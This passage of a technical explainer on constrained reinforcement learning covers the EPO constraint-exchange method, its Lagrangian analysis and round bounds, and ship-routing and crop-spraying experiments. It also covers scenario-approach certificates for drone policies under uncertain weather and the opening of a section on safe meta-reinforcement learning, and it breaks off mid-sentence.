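1. Search $Y$ for an index where the policy exceeds the limit by more than the tolerance $\eta$. If there is none, stop.
2. Add that index to the list.
3. Retrain the policy to maximize reward subject to every constraint on the list.
4. Delete each constraint whose Lagrange multiplier is zero.

The classical exchange method adds the most violated constraint, but EPO accepts any constraint violated by more than $\eta$. Most searches can therefore stop as soon as they find one. Only the last search has to cover all of $Y$, to confirm that no such constraint remains.

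Dropping constraints keeps training manageable. An extra constraint adds only one row to a linear programme, but a neural-network method has to estimate another cost and tune another multiplier throughout each training run.

### A multiplier is the price of a constraint

Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward and $J_y(\pi)$ for its expected total cost at index $y$. Instead of forbidding the agent to exceed the limits on the list $E$, we can charge it for doing so. The resulting objective is the Lagrangian,

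$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, v) = J(\pi) - \sum_{y\in E} v(y)\,\big(J_y(\pi) - u_y\big),$$

where the multiplier $v(y) \ge 0$ is the charge per unit of cost above the limit at $y$. If a charge is too low, the agent pays it and breaks the limit. If it is too high, the agent gives up more reward than it needs to.

At the right level, a multiplier equals the extra reward that the agent could earn per unit of loosening in the limit, for a very small loosening. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* illustrate this with a firm that makes goods from a limited stock of raw materials. The multiplier for a material is the most the firm would pay for one more unit of it. If the firm has material left over, it would pay nothing for more, and the multiplier is zero.

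The reward lost by tightening a constraint can vary widely within one task. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with 25 different fixed multipliers on each of eight tasks and plotted reward against cost. The slope of such a curve is the reward lost per unit reduction in the cost limit. In one navigation task, the curve was steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so tightening the limit from 20 to 10 would lose far more reward than tightening it from 100 to 90.

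In the example from the previous section, the agent takes the first of two actions a share $x$ of the time, and its average cost may not exceed 0.6 at any index. Suppose the first action earns 1 per step. After two rounds, the list contains $y=0.5$ and $y=1$, and the best share is 60%. At $y=1$, raising the limit to 0.61 would let the agent raise the share to 61% and earn 0.01 more, so the price is 1. At $y=0.5$, the cost is 0.5 whatever the agent does, so raising the limit would earn nothing more and the price is 0. EPO therefore deletes $y=0.5$, which doesn't change the best policy.

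The general argument concerns the balance of forces at the best policy. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, then at the solution

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \sum_{y \in E} v(y)\,\nabla_\theta J_y(\pi_\theta).$$

The left side is the gradient of the reward, and the right side is the sum of the constraint gradients, each weighted by its Lagrange multiplier. A constraint with a multiplier of zero adds nothing to the sum, so the equation still holds without it. In a convex problem, this shows that the policy is also optimal when that constraint is dropped.

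### A deleted constraint may have to come back

A constraint that EPO drops because it does not matter for the current policy may matter for a later one. EPO can then restore it, because each search covers all of $Y$, including the dropped indices. But EPO might keep dropping and restoring the same constraints forever.

In a convex problem with a unique solution each round, EPO can never return to an earlier list of constraints, because the reward falls in every round. Each new constraint rules out the current policy, which was the only best one for the list, so the next policy must have a lower reward.

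Without convexity, the argument can fail. Suppose a ship must commit to one of three routes around an island. The northern route is the fastest but breaks the pollution limit at point A. The southern route is slower and breaks the limit at point B. A long outer route stays within the limit at both points.

| Round | Constraint enforced | Best route | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | north | A |
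| 2 | A | south | B |
| 3 | B | north | A |
| 4 | A | south | B |

In round 2, a slightly looser limit at A would not make the northern route acceptable, so A's Lagrange multiplier is zero and EPO deletes A. The same happens to B in round 3. EPO then alternates between the two routes forever, whereas a method that kept both constraints would find the outer route in round 3. A ship that could choose its route at random would avoid this problem, because it could take the northern route just often enough to reach the limit at A, which would give A a positive multiplier.

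EPO's convergence proof excludes such cases by assuming that each policy is the unique optimum for the constraints that remain after deletions. The proof also makes an assumption about curvature. Where that fails, Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest keeping every constraint. The method then still stops after finitely many rounds, by much the same argument as for SI-CRL, but the list of constraints can become very long.

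### A bound on the number of rounds

A revised version of the EPO paper also limits the number of rounds:

$$K \le \frac{2L^2\,(J_{\max} - J^*)}{\mu\,\eta^2}.$$

Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier formulas. Here they stand for the following:

- $K$ is the number of rounds, each of which includes a complete training run.
- $J_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the reward of any policy, and $J^*$ is the best reward of a policy that satisfies every constraint.
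- $L$ is the fastest rate at which the total cost at any index can change as the policy's parameters change.
- $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the Lagrangian at the solutions. It measures how quickly the objective worsens as the parameters move away from the best ones.
- $\eta$ is the tolerance.

The proof shows that every round reduces the reward by at least a fixed amount. When EPO adds an index, the old policy exceeds the limit there by more than $\eta$, and the new policy meets it. The cost at that index therefore falls by more than $\eta$. Since the cost changes at a rate of at most $L$ with respect to the parameters, the parameters must move by more than $\eta/L$.

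The old policy was the best one for its list, so moving away from it loses reward. The new policy satisfies all the old list's constraints and cannot make up the loss by breaking them. With a curvature of at least $\mu$, a move of length $d$ loses at least $\mu d^2/2$, so the reward falls by more than

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left(\frac{\eta}{L}\right)^2 = \frac{\mu\eta^2}{2L^2}$$

per round. It starts no higher than $J_{\max}$ and cannot fall below $J^*$, because the best fully safe policy is always among those that satisfy the list. Dividing the gap by the minimum loss gives the bound.

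For example, let $L = \mu = 1$, with a reward gap of 5 and a tolerance of 0.1. Each round then uses up at least 0.005 of the gap, so there can be at most 1,000 rounds. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 quadruples the limit to 4,000, and a tolerance of 0.01 raises it to 100,000.

Unlike the bound for SI-CRL, this one does not contain the dimension of $Y$. The SI-CRL bound comes from counting how many well-separated points fit into the index set, while this one comes from counting how many losses of reward fit between $J_{\max}$ and $J^*$. Whether the constraints cover a line or a six-dimensional region therefore makes no difference to the bound, as long as $L$ and $\mu$ stay the same. The dimension still affects how much computation each search takes, which the bound does not include.

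### Curvature and large policy changes

The assumption of positive curvature excludes some simple problems. In the example with two actions, both the reward and the costs are linear in the share $x$, so the Lagrangian has no curvature ($\mu=0$). The bound is then infinite, although the method needs only two rounds.

The best parameters for a neural network are not unique, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the policy. Many networks also have directions in which the parameters can move without affecting the policy, and the curvature in those directions is zero. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how the number of rounds depends on the tolerance than for predicting how many rounds a real network will need.

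The proof also uses a quadratic approximation, which is accurate only if the policy changes little from round to round. The assumption that the Lagrangian has a curvature of at least $\mu$ covers only the solutions. If it held everywhere, the size of the change would not matter. A new constraint near the middle of a ship's route could make the ship pass the reserve on the other side. That change is too large to estimate the lost reward from the curvature at the old route.

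### Inexact training

The theory further assumes that each training run finds the exact optimum for its list. EPO's implementation uses PPO-Lag, which combines the PPO algorithm with automatic adjustment of the multipliers. After each batch of experience, it updates a multiplier $\lambda$ by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\text{cost} - \text{limit})\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it has room to spare.

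These adjustments lag behind the agent's behaviour. By the time the cost falls to the limit, the multiplier is often too high, so the cost keeps falling. The multiplier then drops too far and the cost rises again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to these oscillations. They proposed a multiplier that also responds to the current size of the violation and to how quickly the cost is changing, much as an industrial controller would.

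Spoor and colleagues measured how close such methods come to their cost limits, using two limits for each of the eight tasks and ten runs per combination. With PPO-Lag, the average cost near the end of training exceeded the limit in four of the 16 combinations, by between 1% and 11%. The industrial-style controller exceeded it in seven, though they tested only one setting, which left out the response to changes in cost. Runs varied widely. In a running task with a limit of 400, PPO-Lag's average cost was 315 with a standard deviation of 191, so some runs were probably well over the limit. They conclude that Lagrangian methods are "not strict constraint enforcers by design".

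An error of 11% may not be serious for EPO, which searches for violations after each training run and allows small ones within its tolerance $\eta$. But if PPO-Lag consistently settles slightly above a limit, and by more than $\eta$, adding constraints will not help because the violated constraint is already on the list.

Deletion is more delicate, because it depends on whether a multiplier is exactly zero. A temporary dip in cost can push an important constraint's multiplier to zero just as training ends. EPO will then delete the constraint and may have to restore it a round later, which the bound on the number of rounds does not account for. EPO can also keep an unnecessary constraint for too long. Spoor and colleagues started $\lambda$ at 1 and used a step size of 0.035. With those settings, the rule above implies that a constraint with 0.01 to spare would need about 2,900 updates for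 its multiplier to reach zero. Until then it stays on the list, which wastes computation but does not make the policy less safe.

### A clean search does not prove safety

EPO's implementation searches a series of grids, from 8 points per dimension up to 32, for the largest excess over any limit. On each grid, it finds the point with the largest excess. If that excess is more than $\eta$, the search ends and the point is added to the list. If it is between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, a local optimiser starts from that point and looks for a larger excess nearby. Otherwise, or if the optimiser finds nothing, the search moves on to the next grid.

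This procedure can miss a violation in two ways. If a narrow peak lies between grid points that are all well within their limits, the local search never starts. If the worst grid point lies on the slope of a broad peak that stays within its limit, the optimiser may climb that peak and miss a sharper one elsewhere that exceeds its limit.

In two dimensions, the finest grid has 1,024 points, which is probably enough for pollution that spreads smoothly. In six dimensions, even the coarsest grid has about 262,000 points and the finest about a billion. To prove that the excess never exceeds $\eta$ anywhere, the designer would need a bound on how much it can rise between neighbouring grid points, and EPO would have to stop only when the excess at every grid point was below $\eta$ by at least that amount.

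The search also relies on estimated costs. EPO trains one neural network, a critic, that takes a state and an index and predicts the future cost at that index. EPO therefore doesn't need a separate network for each point of $Y$, but the theorem assumes that the critic's estimates are correct. If the critic underestimates the pollution somewhere, even a perfect search can miss a violation there.

### A wider detour around the reserve

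In the first experiment, Zhang, Yang and colleagues make the ship-routing problem harder by letting pollution fall more slowly with the distance $d$ from the ship, as $e^{-15d}$ instead of $e^{-20d}$. The limits are unchanged, so a ship passing the central reserve in a straight line, in steps of 0.1, must now stay about 0.35 away from it instead of about 0.25.

EPO found a fairly short route around the reserve, and its largest violation fell to nearly zero. SI-CPPO also avoided the reserve but violated some of the limits. During training, it swung between short routes that polluted too much and safer ones that were longer than necessary. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute this to SI-CPPO alternating between improving reward and reducing the worst violation. EPO can do both in the same update because its objective includes a penalty for every listed constraint.

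EPO's list rarely held more than ten constraints, which suggests that only a small part of the region restricts the route. The first version of the paper averaged its results over 10 random seeds, and the revision used 20. The revision multiplied the violations by 100 to make them visible on a map, so SI-CPPO's were probably small in absolute terms. But the limit at the reserve is only 0.02, so even a small excess can be a large fraction of it.

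### Crop spraying and the 10,000-point grid

The second experiment uses lower limits instead of upper limits as constraints. An aircraft crosses a field 20 units long and 2 wide, and every point must receive at least a certain amount of pesticide. The required amount peaks at 2.8 at three planting centres, which alternate between the two sides of the middle line, and falls off quickly around them. At each step, a point at distance $d$ from the aircraft receives an amount $1/(1+d^2)$ of pesticide.

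The aircraft earns a small reward for moving forward and a reward of 10 for reaching the far edge. The reward has a discount factor of 0.95, which encourages the aircraft to finish quickly, while the pesticide total has no discount. A straight flight would be quickest, but the aircraft has to weave towards the planting centres to give them enough pesticide.

For this task the revised paper compared EPO with CRPO, the algorithm for finitely many constraints, on fixed grids of 100, 2,500 and 10,000 points. With finer grids, CRPO's route moved closer to the centres and the shortfalls shrank, but some remained even with 10,000 points. EPO met the demand everywhere with about five constraints on its list at a time. SI-CPPO reduced its violations more slowly than EPO, and its route left significant shortfalls. All results were averages over 20 seeds.

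The gaps between points in a fixed grid, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues blame for CRPO's failure, can explain only part of it. If the 10,000 points are evenly spaced, neighbours are at most 0.2 apart, and the shortfall can rise by only about 0.06 between them, or 2% of the demand at a planting centre. Any larger shortfall must come from CRPO's training, which corrects violated constraints one at a time and may never settle on a route that satisfies them all. EPO's search grids were also coarser than the largest CRPO grid. EPO's advantage probably comes more from the local search and from training on a few relevant constraints at once than from checking more of the field.

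### A tolerance half as large as the limit

When EPO stops after a successful search, the theorem guarantees that the policy exceeds no limit by more than $\eta$ and that its reward is at least $J^*$. The reward can exceed $J^*$ only because the policy may exceed the limits slightly. As $\eta$ shrinks towards zero, the reward approaches $J^*$, provided the set of nearly feasible policies is bounded.

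In the ship-routing experiment, $\eta$ was 0.01 and the limit at the centre of the reserve was 0.02. The theorem would therefore allow a route that left 0.03 there, 50% more than the limit. At a distance of 0.2 from the centre, the limit is about 0.29, so the same tolerance is only 3% of it. In relative terms, the guarantee is weakest at the place the constraints are meant to protect. The measured violations were much smaller than the theorem permits, but they come from simulated runs on one map.

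A smaller tolerance would tighten the guarantee but take much more computation. To allow an excess of only 1% at the centre, $\eta$ would have to be 0.0002, which multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by 2,500. Keeping the tolerance and lowering every limit by 0.01 before training takes much less computation, and a designer could take the same precaution with SI-CRL. A ship can satisfy the lowered limits here by following two edges of the square, which leaves only about 0.005 at the centre but makes the voyage about 40% longer than the direct route.

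## Certifying a drone policy for weather it has not met

The methods for routing ships and spraying crops search for the constraint that a policy violates most, which is possible because they can evaluate the constraint at any index. A drone operator can't do this for weather. Each kind of weather changes how the drone moves, so it is a separate environment with its own transition probabilities, and the operator learns about it only by flying in it. In the scenario approach, the designer instead draws a finite number of constraints at random, finds a solution that satisfies them, and bounds the probability that this solution violates a newly drawn one.

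### Random constraints instead of the worst one

Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, set out the idea for convex problems. They treat the constraint index as random, with a distribution $\mathbb{P}$, and define the violation probability of a solution as the probability that it breaks a constraint drawn from $\mathbb{P}$. If a problem has $n$ variables and the designer solves it with $N$ randomly drawn constraints, the solution's violation probability is on average at most

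$$\frac{n}{N+1}.$$

This holds for every distribution, including one that nobody knows.

To see why, suppose we have one variable and want the largest number that stays under $N$ random ceilings. The answer is the lowest ceiling. A new ceiling rules out this answer only if it is lower than all the others. Each of the $N+1$ ceilings is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is $1/(N+1)$. With $n$ variables, at most $n$ constraints determine the solution, so the same argument gives a chance of at most $n/(N+1)$.

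Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, applied the method to control problems that are hard to solve for every possible case. The designer has to accept a design that is robust in a large majority of situations instead of all of them, but can choose how large that majority is (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009).

An average is not yet a guarantee about the particular sample that a designer happens to draw. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, supplied one. For a convex problem with $d$ variables, the probability that the violation probability exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most

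$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

No smaller bound can hold for all convex problems, because some of them reach it exactly. In one example, a designer draws 1,650 points in the plane from an unknown distribution and solves a three-variable problem to find the narrowest strip that contains them all. With confidence 99.999%, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution. The best earlier formula gave a confidence below zero for the same claim and so provided no guarantee.

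### The simplest bound

With one variable, the sum reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which we can also derive directly. Take a fixed policy and a stated level of performance, and suppose that the policy meets the level in $N$ independently drawn environments. If its violation risk were more than $\varepsilon$, it would meet the level in each environment with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, and in all $N$ with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Setting this equal to a small number $\beta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

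$$\varepsilon = 1-\beta^{1/N}.$$

With confidence $1-\beta$, the violation risk is at most this large. For 300 environments and $\beta = 0.01$, it is about 1.5%.

The operator may also set the level afterwards to the policy's worst performance in the $N$ environments. The risk at that level can exceed $\varepsilon$ only if all $N$ draws missed the fraction $\varepsilon$ of environments where the policy performs worst, which again has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

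Reducing the bound on the risk to 0.1% at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 environments. The number grows much more slowly with confidence, only tripling from 99% to 99.9999%.

The bound does not depend on how many quantities describe an environment. The drone model below has 15, so a grid with ten values of each would contain $10^{15}$ environments. However, a sufficiently fine grid could in principle protect every environment, whereas the sample leaves a small fraction unprotected.

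In *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees*, Oura and Ito (2025) apply the same formula to sampled environments to identify states that make a later failure more likely.

### Parametric MDPs and the drone

A parametric MDP is a family of MDPs with the same states and actions. Its transition probabilities $P_\theta(s'|s,a)$ depend on a parameter $\theta$, such as the strength and direction of the wind. An uncertain parametric MDP adds a probability distribution over $\theta$, which may be unknown. If $J(\pi,\theta)$ is the performance of policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$, the violation risk at level $\tilde J$ is

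$$r(\pi,\tilde J) = \mathbb{P}\{\theta : J(\pi,\theta) < \tilde J\}.$$

The main example in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) is a drone that has to reach a target zone without first hitting an obstacle. A policy's performance is the probability that the drone succeeds, called the reach-avoid probability. In light wind the drone can take a short route between the obstacles, but a policy for all weathers may need a longer route through open space. Each of the 15 parameters sets how likely the drone is to drift off course at one position along the $x$-axis.

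### When the sampled environments are fully known

Earlier work assumed that the designer knows the transition probabilities of every sampled environment exactly. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, formulate the task as a semi-infinite programme and replace its infinitely many environments with 200 random ones. They improve the policy step by step, each time for the sampled environment where it currently performs worst.

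The policy is certified on the same 200 environments it was trained on, which weakens the risk bound. A robust policy often does equally badly in several environments, because improving it in one would make it worse in another. Each environment that ties for worst helps determine the policy, and the risk bound rises with the number of these environments. For a drone in uniformly distributed wind, training took about a day and produced a policy with a guaranteed success probability of 19.5%. The risk bound was 24.5% at 99.999% confidence, and the risk measured in tests was 7.7%.

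Rickard and colleagues compared this with an older method by Badings and colleagues, which computes a separate policy for each environment. The older method achieved a higher level, 30.1%, with a risk bound of only 5.6%, the value the simple formula gives for 200 environments at this confidence. But it guarantees only that a good enough policy exists for the next environment. To use that policy, the operator must measure the wind exactly and compute the policy before take-off. When Rickard and colleagues computed a policy for one draw of the wind and tested it in another, it missed the stated level about 75% of the time.

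### Separate environments for training and verification

Schnitzer and colleagues drop the assumption that the sampled environments are known. They observe only trajectories, which are records of states, actions and the states that followed. They also keep training and certification apart:

1. Draw 600 environments and put half in a training set and half in a verification set.
2. Train a policy on the training set and then leave it unchanged.
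3. Use trajectories from each verification environment to compute a lower bound on the policy's performance there.
4. Take the lowest of the 300 bounds as the guaranteed level $\tilde J$, and calculate the violation risk that goes with it.

The designer trains and certifies on separate environments, so the policy is fixed before certification and the bound has to account for only one variable, the level $\tilde J$. If the designer used the same environments for both, the policy would be part of the solution, and $d$ in Campi and Garatti's formula would have to count its parameters. The drone model has 4,096 states, so even a simple table of actions has thousands of entries. When $d$ is larger than $N$, the formula gives 1, which guarantees nothing. The formula also requires a convex problem, and choosing one policy for several environments is generally not convex.

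Some other problems are easier to make convex. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses the scenario approach to certify that a system stays safe forever under random disturbances. Its unknowns are coefficients that enter every sampled constraint linearly, so the constraints are convex.

Because the policy is fixed before verification, the verification works however the designer trained it. Schnitzer and colleagues tried two training methods. One merges the models of all the training environments into a single cautious model and computes the best policy for its worst case. The other uses a form of reinforcement learning to improve the policy's performance in the worst training environment. On the drone, the first method reached a guaranteed level of 0.71 and the second 0.67.

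Neither method was always better. In a task where an agent tries to reach the end of a chain of states, the reinforcement learning policy needed at most 128 steps on average, compared with 487 for the other method's policy. For a semi-autonomous vehicle, reinforcement learning produced a policy with a guaranteed success probability of only 0.0002. That policy also had a risk bound of 2.7%, so a low risk bound does not mean that a policy is good.

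### Interval MDPs

Schnitzer and colleagues build an interval MDP to get a lower bound on performance in one environment. An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. As in SI-CRL, they put a confidence interval around each observed frequency.

Suppose the drone tried 1,000 times to fly forward from a certain cell and drifted into an obstacle 10 times, so the estimated probability is 1%. At 99.99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality only places the true probability below about 8%. The Wilson score interval, which Schnitzer and colleagues use, places it between 0.3% and 3.2%.

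An algorithm called robust dynamic programming then works backwards from the target, using the least favourable probability in each transition's interval. If the real environment's probabilities lie inside the intervals, the policy performs at least as well as calculated. The caution accumulates along a route. For five cells like the one above, the worst-case chance of drifting is 3.2% per cell, so the certified chance of passing all five is 85%. If the true chance of drifting is 1% per cell, the real chance of passing all five is 95%.

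A designer who knows that one parameter governs several transitions can pool their counts. If it governs all five cells, 50 drifts in 5,000 attempts reduce the upper limit to 1.7%, and the certified chance rises to 92%. Schnitzer and colleagues pool counts this way in their main experiments.

The intervals must all be correct at once. Schnitzer and colleagues allow a 1 in 10,000 chance that at least one interval in an environment is wrong, and divide this allowance among the unknown transitions. The drone model has 86,912 transitions, so without pooling or other knowledge, each interval can have only about a one in a billion chance of being wrong. This makes a typical interval a little over 50% wider than it would be at 1 in 10,000.

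Interval MDPs also lose information about which transitions go together. Rickard and colleagues point out that wind may push a drone into an obstacle on its left or on its right, but is unlikely to do both. A worst case that treats the transitions separately includes both. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) develops sets of plausible models that preserve more of this information. These sets are substantially tighter than intervals and still have PAC guarantees, but computing a policy becomes harder as the sets get tighter.

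### Allowing for a few wrong estimates

The simple bound of 1.5% assumes that we know the policy's performance in all 300 verification environments. We have only a lower bound for each environment, and each bound is valid with probability 99.99%. The probability that all 300 are valid is $0.9999^{300}$, or about 97%. Schnitzer and colleagues want 99% confidence, so they cannot rely on every bound being valid.

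Their Theorem 1 solves this by allowing for a small number $j$ of invalid bounds. In those environments, the policy's true performance may be below the guaranteed level without anyone noticing. The theorem therefore treats them as if the policy had failed there. Let $p_j$ be the probability that more than $j$ bounds are invalid. The risk bound $\varepsilon$ is then the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{300}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{300-i} = 0.01 - p_j.$$

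The left side is the probability of at most $j$ failures in 300 environments when the true risk is $\varepsilon$. The right side is the permitted 1% chance of error, minus the part that covers the possibility of more than $j$ invalid bounds.

| Invalid bounds allowed for | Probability that more are invalid | Resulting risk bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | none, since this exceeds 1% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 2.2% |
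| 2 | 0.0004% | 2.8% |

Schnitzer and colleagues report a bound of 2.7%, close to the last row. Allowing for one invalid bound gives a lower figure, so their certificate seems slightly more conservative than the theorem requires. With either figure, estimating performance from trajectories adds only about one percentage point to the 1.5% for known environments.

### Results on six benchmarks

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on six standard problems, with up to a million trajectories in each environment. They used 300 verification environments for five of the problems and 150 for Firewire, a communication protocol in which two devices compete to become the root of a network. To check the bounds, they ran each final policy in 1,000 new environments and measured how often it missed the guaranteed level. The table gives the better of the two policies for each problem.

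| Benchmark | Measure of performance | Guaranteed level | Risk bound | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Probability of reaching the target safely | at least 0.71 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft | Probability of crossing without a collision | at least 0.59 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | Probability of arriving without losing contact for too long | at least 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
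| Betting game | Expected coins after eight bets, starting with ten | at least 30.65 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Chain | Expected steps to reach the end | at most 128 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Firewire | Probability of completion, which the policy minimises | at most 0.197 | 5.5% | 0.4% |

The guaranteed levels are close to the real success probabilities. In the worst of the drone's verification environments, the policy's real success probability was 0.711, against a certified 0.710. This precision took a million trajectories in each of 300 environments, or 300 million flights, which is feasible only in a simulator.

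The risk bounds look loose by comparison, since 2.7% is nine times the measured 0.3%. By the argument about ceilings, the next environment is worse than all 300 earlier ones with probability 1/301, or 0.33%, which is about what the tests found. Most of the gap arises because the bound must hold with high confidence, so it has to cover unlucky samples that miss the bad environments. The measured figure is also uncertain, as it rests on three failures in 1,000 environments.

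### Discarding the worst environments

A single terrible environment can pull the guaranteed level down for all the others. Theorem 2 lets the user ignore the $k$ worst verification environments and take the next lowest performance as the guaranteed level. The level can then rise, but so does the risk of missing it:

| Environments discarded | Risk bound for the drone | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|
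| 0 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The bound stays useful because only a few of the constraints a designer keeps determine the final decision, as *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) explains. Here, the decision depends on just one, the worst remaining environment.

Discarding the ten environments changes only the stated guarantee, not the policy, so the drone does as badly in them as before. Schnitzer and colleagues plot the gain in the guaranteed level for the betting game but give no figures for the drone, so it is hard to judge whether discarding is worthwhile for the drone.

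The user must also choose $k$ before seeing the results. Picking the most attractive cut-off after looking at the 300 performances involves many comparisons, and the theorem accounts for only one. Oura and Ito allow for such a choice by dividing the permitted error by the number of samples.

### Certifying a policy from its results alone

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, run the policy repeatedly in each sampled environment and put a confidence bound directly on its average result, without using interval MDPs. For example, if a drone succeeds in 750 of 1,000 flights, its true success probability in that environment is at least about 0.70, with 99.99% confidence. The bound does not depend on the number of states in the model, and the method also works without a model.

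In this version, the user first fixes the required level, then counts how many environments fall short of it. Because that count depends on the data, the theorem divides the permitted error by $N+1$. This raises the risk bound from 2.8% to about 5% for 300 environments, with the same confidence settings as before and no environment below the level.

The new guarantees were nevertheless consistently tighter than those from interval MDPs in a grid world where an agent crosses one of two slippery bridges. The difference grew on a larger grid, because an interval MDP has to divide its permitted error among more transitions. The new method also gave informative guarantees for simulated walking and running robots, whose states are continuous. The bridge experiment used 1,000 runs in each of 200 environments, which is far fewer than 300 million but would still be a lot of flights for a real drone.

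Unlike interval MDPs, the method requires that, for tasks with no time limit, the result observed so far never overstate the final one. Reaching a target meets this requirement because later events cannot undo it, but staying out of danger forever does not, since a drone that has been safe for an hour can still crash.

### What a guarantee of 71% covers

The drone's certificate guarantees, with 99% confidence, that in at least 97.3% of environments the drone has at least a 71% chance of reaching its target safely. The probability of success on a single flight in newly drawn weather is therefore at least $0.973 \times 0.71$, or about 69%. This gives the operator a lower bound on the drone's reliability, but a drone that may fail on about three flights in ten is not very reliable.

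The certificate also gives no lower limit on performance in the other 2.7% of environments, and the drone might crash on every flight there. These failures would cluster, because everyone flying in that weather faces the same conditions. Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example of how much can depend on a rare case. They minimize a variable $x$ that must be at least 1,000,000 in one case in a million and at least 0 in all others. The smallest $x$ that satisfies every constraint is 1,000,000, but it drops to 0 if the rare case is ignored. A random sample of a few hundred cases would almost certainly miss the rare one.

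The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that the remaining risk of a violation can be undesirable in safety-critical uses. It suggests relying instead on a known limit on how quickly the outcome changes from one environment to another. This can provide protection in every environment, but it brings back the covering problem.

When even one failure is unacceptable, as in some medical decisions, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues recommend a guarantee for the next single episode instead of for average performance in an environment. Each data point then pairs a new environment with one run in it. Further runs in the same environment are not independent evidence, so this guarantee requires many more environments.

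The bounds also assume that the verification environments are independent draws from the distribution that the drone will meet in use. This was true in the experiment because the simulator drew the drift parameters and the test environments from the same distribution. Outdoors, one day's weather tends to resemble the previous day's, so consecutive days are not independent draws. If 300 consecutive days contained only as much variety as 30 independent ones, the simple bound would rise from 1.5% to 14%.

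A change of season or location can have a similar effect. If no kind of weather becomes more than ten times as common as it was during verification, a risk bound of 2.7% rises to 27%. Without any limit on the change, the certificate guarantees nothing about the new conditions. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues leave such shifts to future work and give the move from a simulator to the real world as the main case.

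Sometimes the decision itself changes the distribution of constraints. For example, an operator who trusts a certified drone might start flying it on days once considered too windy. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the scenario approach to such cases by letting the distribution depend on the solution in use.

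## Safe adaptation to a new environment after training on many

The drone's certificate applies to a fixed policy, so the drone may take its cautious all-weather route even on a calm day. Meta-reinforcement learning instead trains an agent on many environments so it can learn a good policy for a new one from little experience. Constrained meta-reinforcement learning adds a cost limit in the new environment, and its strictest version requires safe exploration.

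*A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gave the first provable guarantees for this kind of problem. It bounds the reward shortfall and the constraint violations averaged over a series of tasks, and the bounds tighten as the tasks become more alike. But an agent can meet a bound on the average and still badly violate a constraint in one task. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, by Tingting Ni and Maryam Kamgarpour, gives a stronger guarantee that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries in a newly drawn environment is feasible.

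### One policy that is safe everywhere

Like Vignola and colleagues, Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the agent has something safe to do from the start. A single policy $\pi_s$ must stay inside the limit in every environment $M$ of the family, by a safety margin $\xi > 0$:

$$V_c^{M}(\pi_s) \le u - \xi \quad \text{for every } M.$$

This is a simultaneous version of Slater's condition, a standard assumption in constrained optimisation. The ordinary condition would only require each environment to have a policy that satisfies its constraints with a margin, and that policy could differ between environments.

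Suppose a robot has to walk along a ridge in a strong crosswind. It should keep to the western side if the wind blows from the west, and to the eastern side if it blows from the east. Each environment has a safe policy, but if the ridge is narrow, no single policy that ignores the wind is safe in both. The simultaneous condition then fails, and the method has no safe policy to start from. A robot that can stay put usually satisfies the condition, although it earns no reward at first, but an aircraft already in flight does not have that option.

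### Training: collect environments until they cover the rest

Training takes place in simulation, where breaking a limit does no harm. It has three stages:

1. Draw $N$ environments from the distribution and select a short list, such that nearly all of the $N$ lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some environment on the list. If the list is too long for $N$ samples to show that it covers the distribution, double $N$ and start again.
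2. For each environment on the list, compute a near-optimal policy.
3. Find one policy $\pi_s$ that is feasible for the whole list with margin $\xi$.

For each environment, the agent also stores the reward and cost it expects there from that environment's own policy and from $\pi_s$. It will later compare these predictions with what happens.

Stage 1 selects environments greedily. It picks the environment with the most neighbours within $\varepsilon$, sets those neighbours aside, and repeats until at most a fraction $3\delta$ of the sample remains. The length of the resulting list is at most about $2\ln(1/\delta)$ times the covering number $C$ of the distribution. With high probability, stage 1 produces a list for which a newly drawn environment has at least a $1-6\delta$ chance of lying within $\varepsilon$ of an environment on it.

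The theorem needs a very small $\delta$ to be useful. Its overall confidence, which covers the training sample, the draw of the new environment and the results there, is

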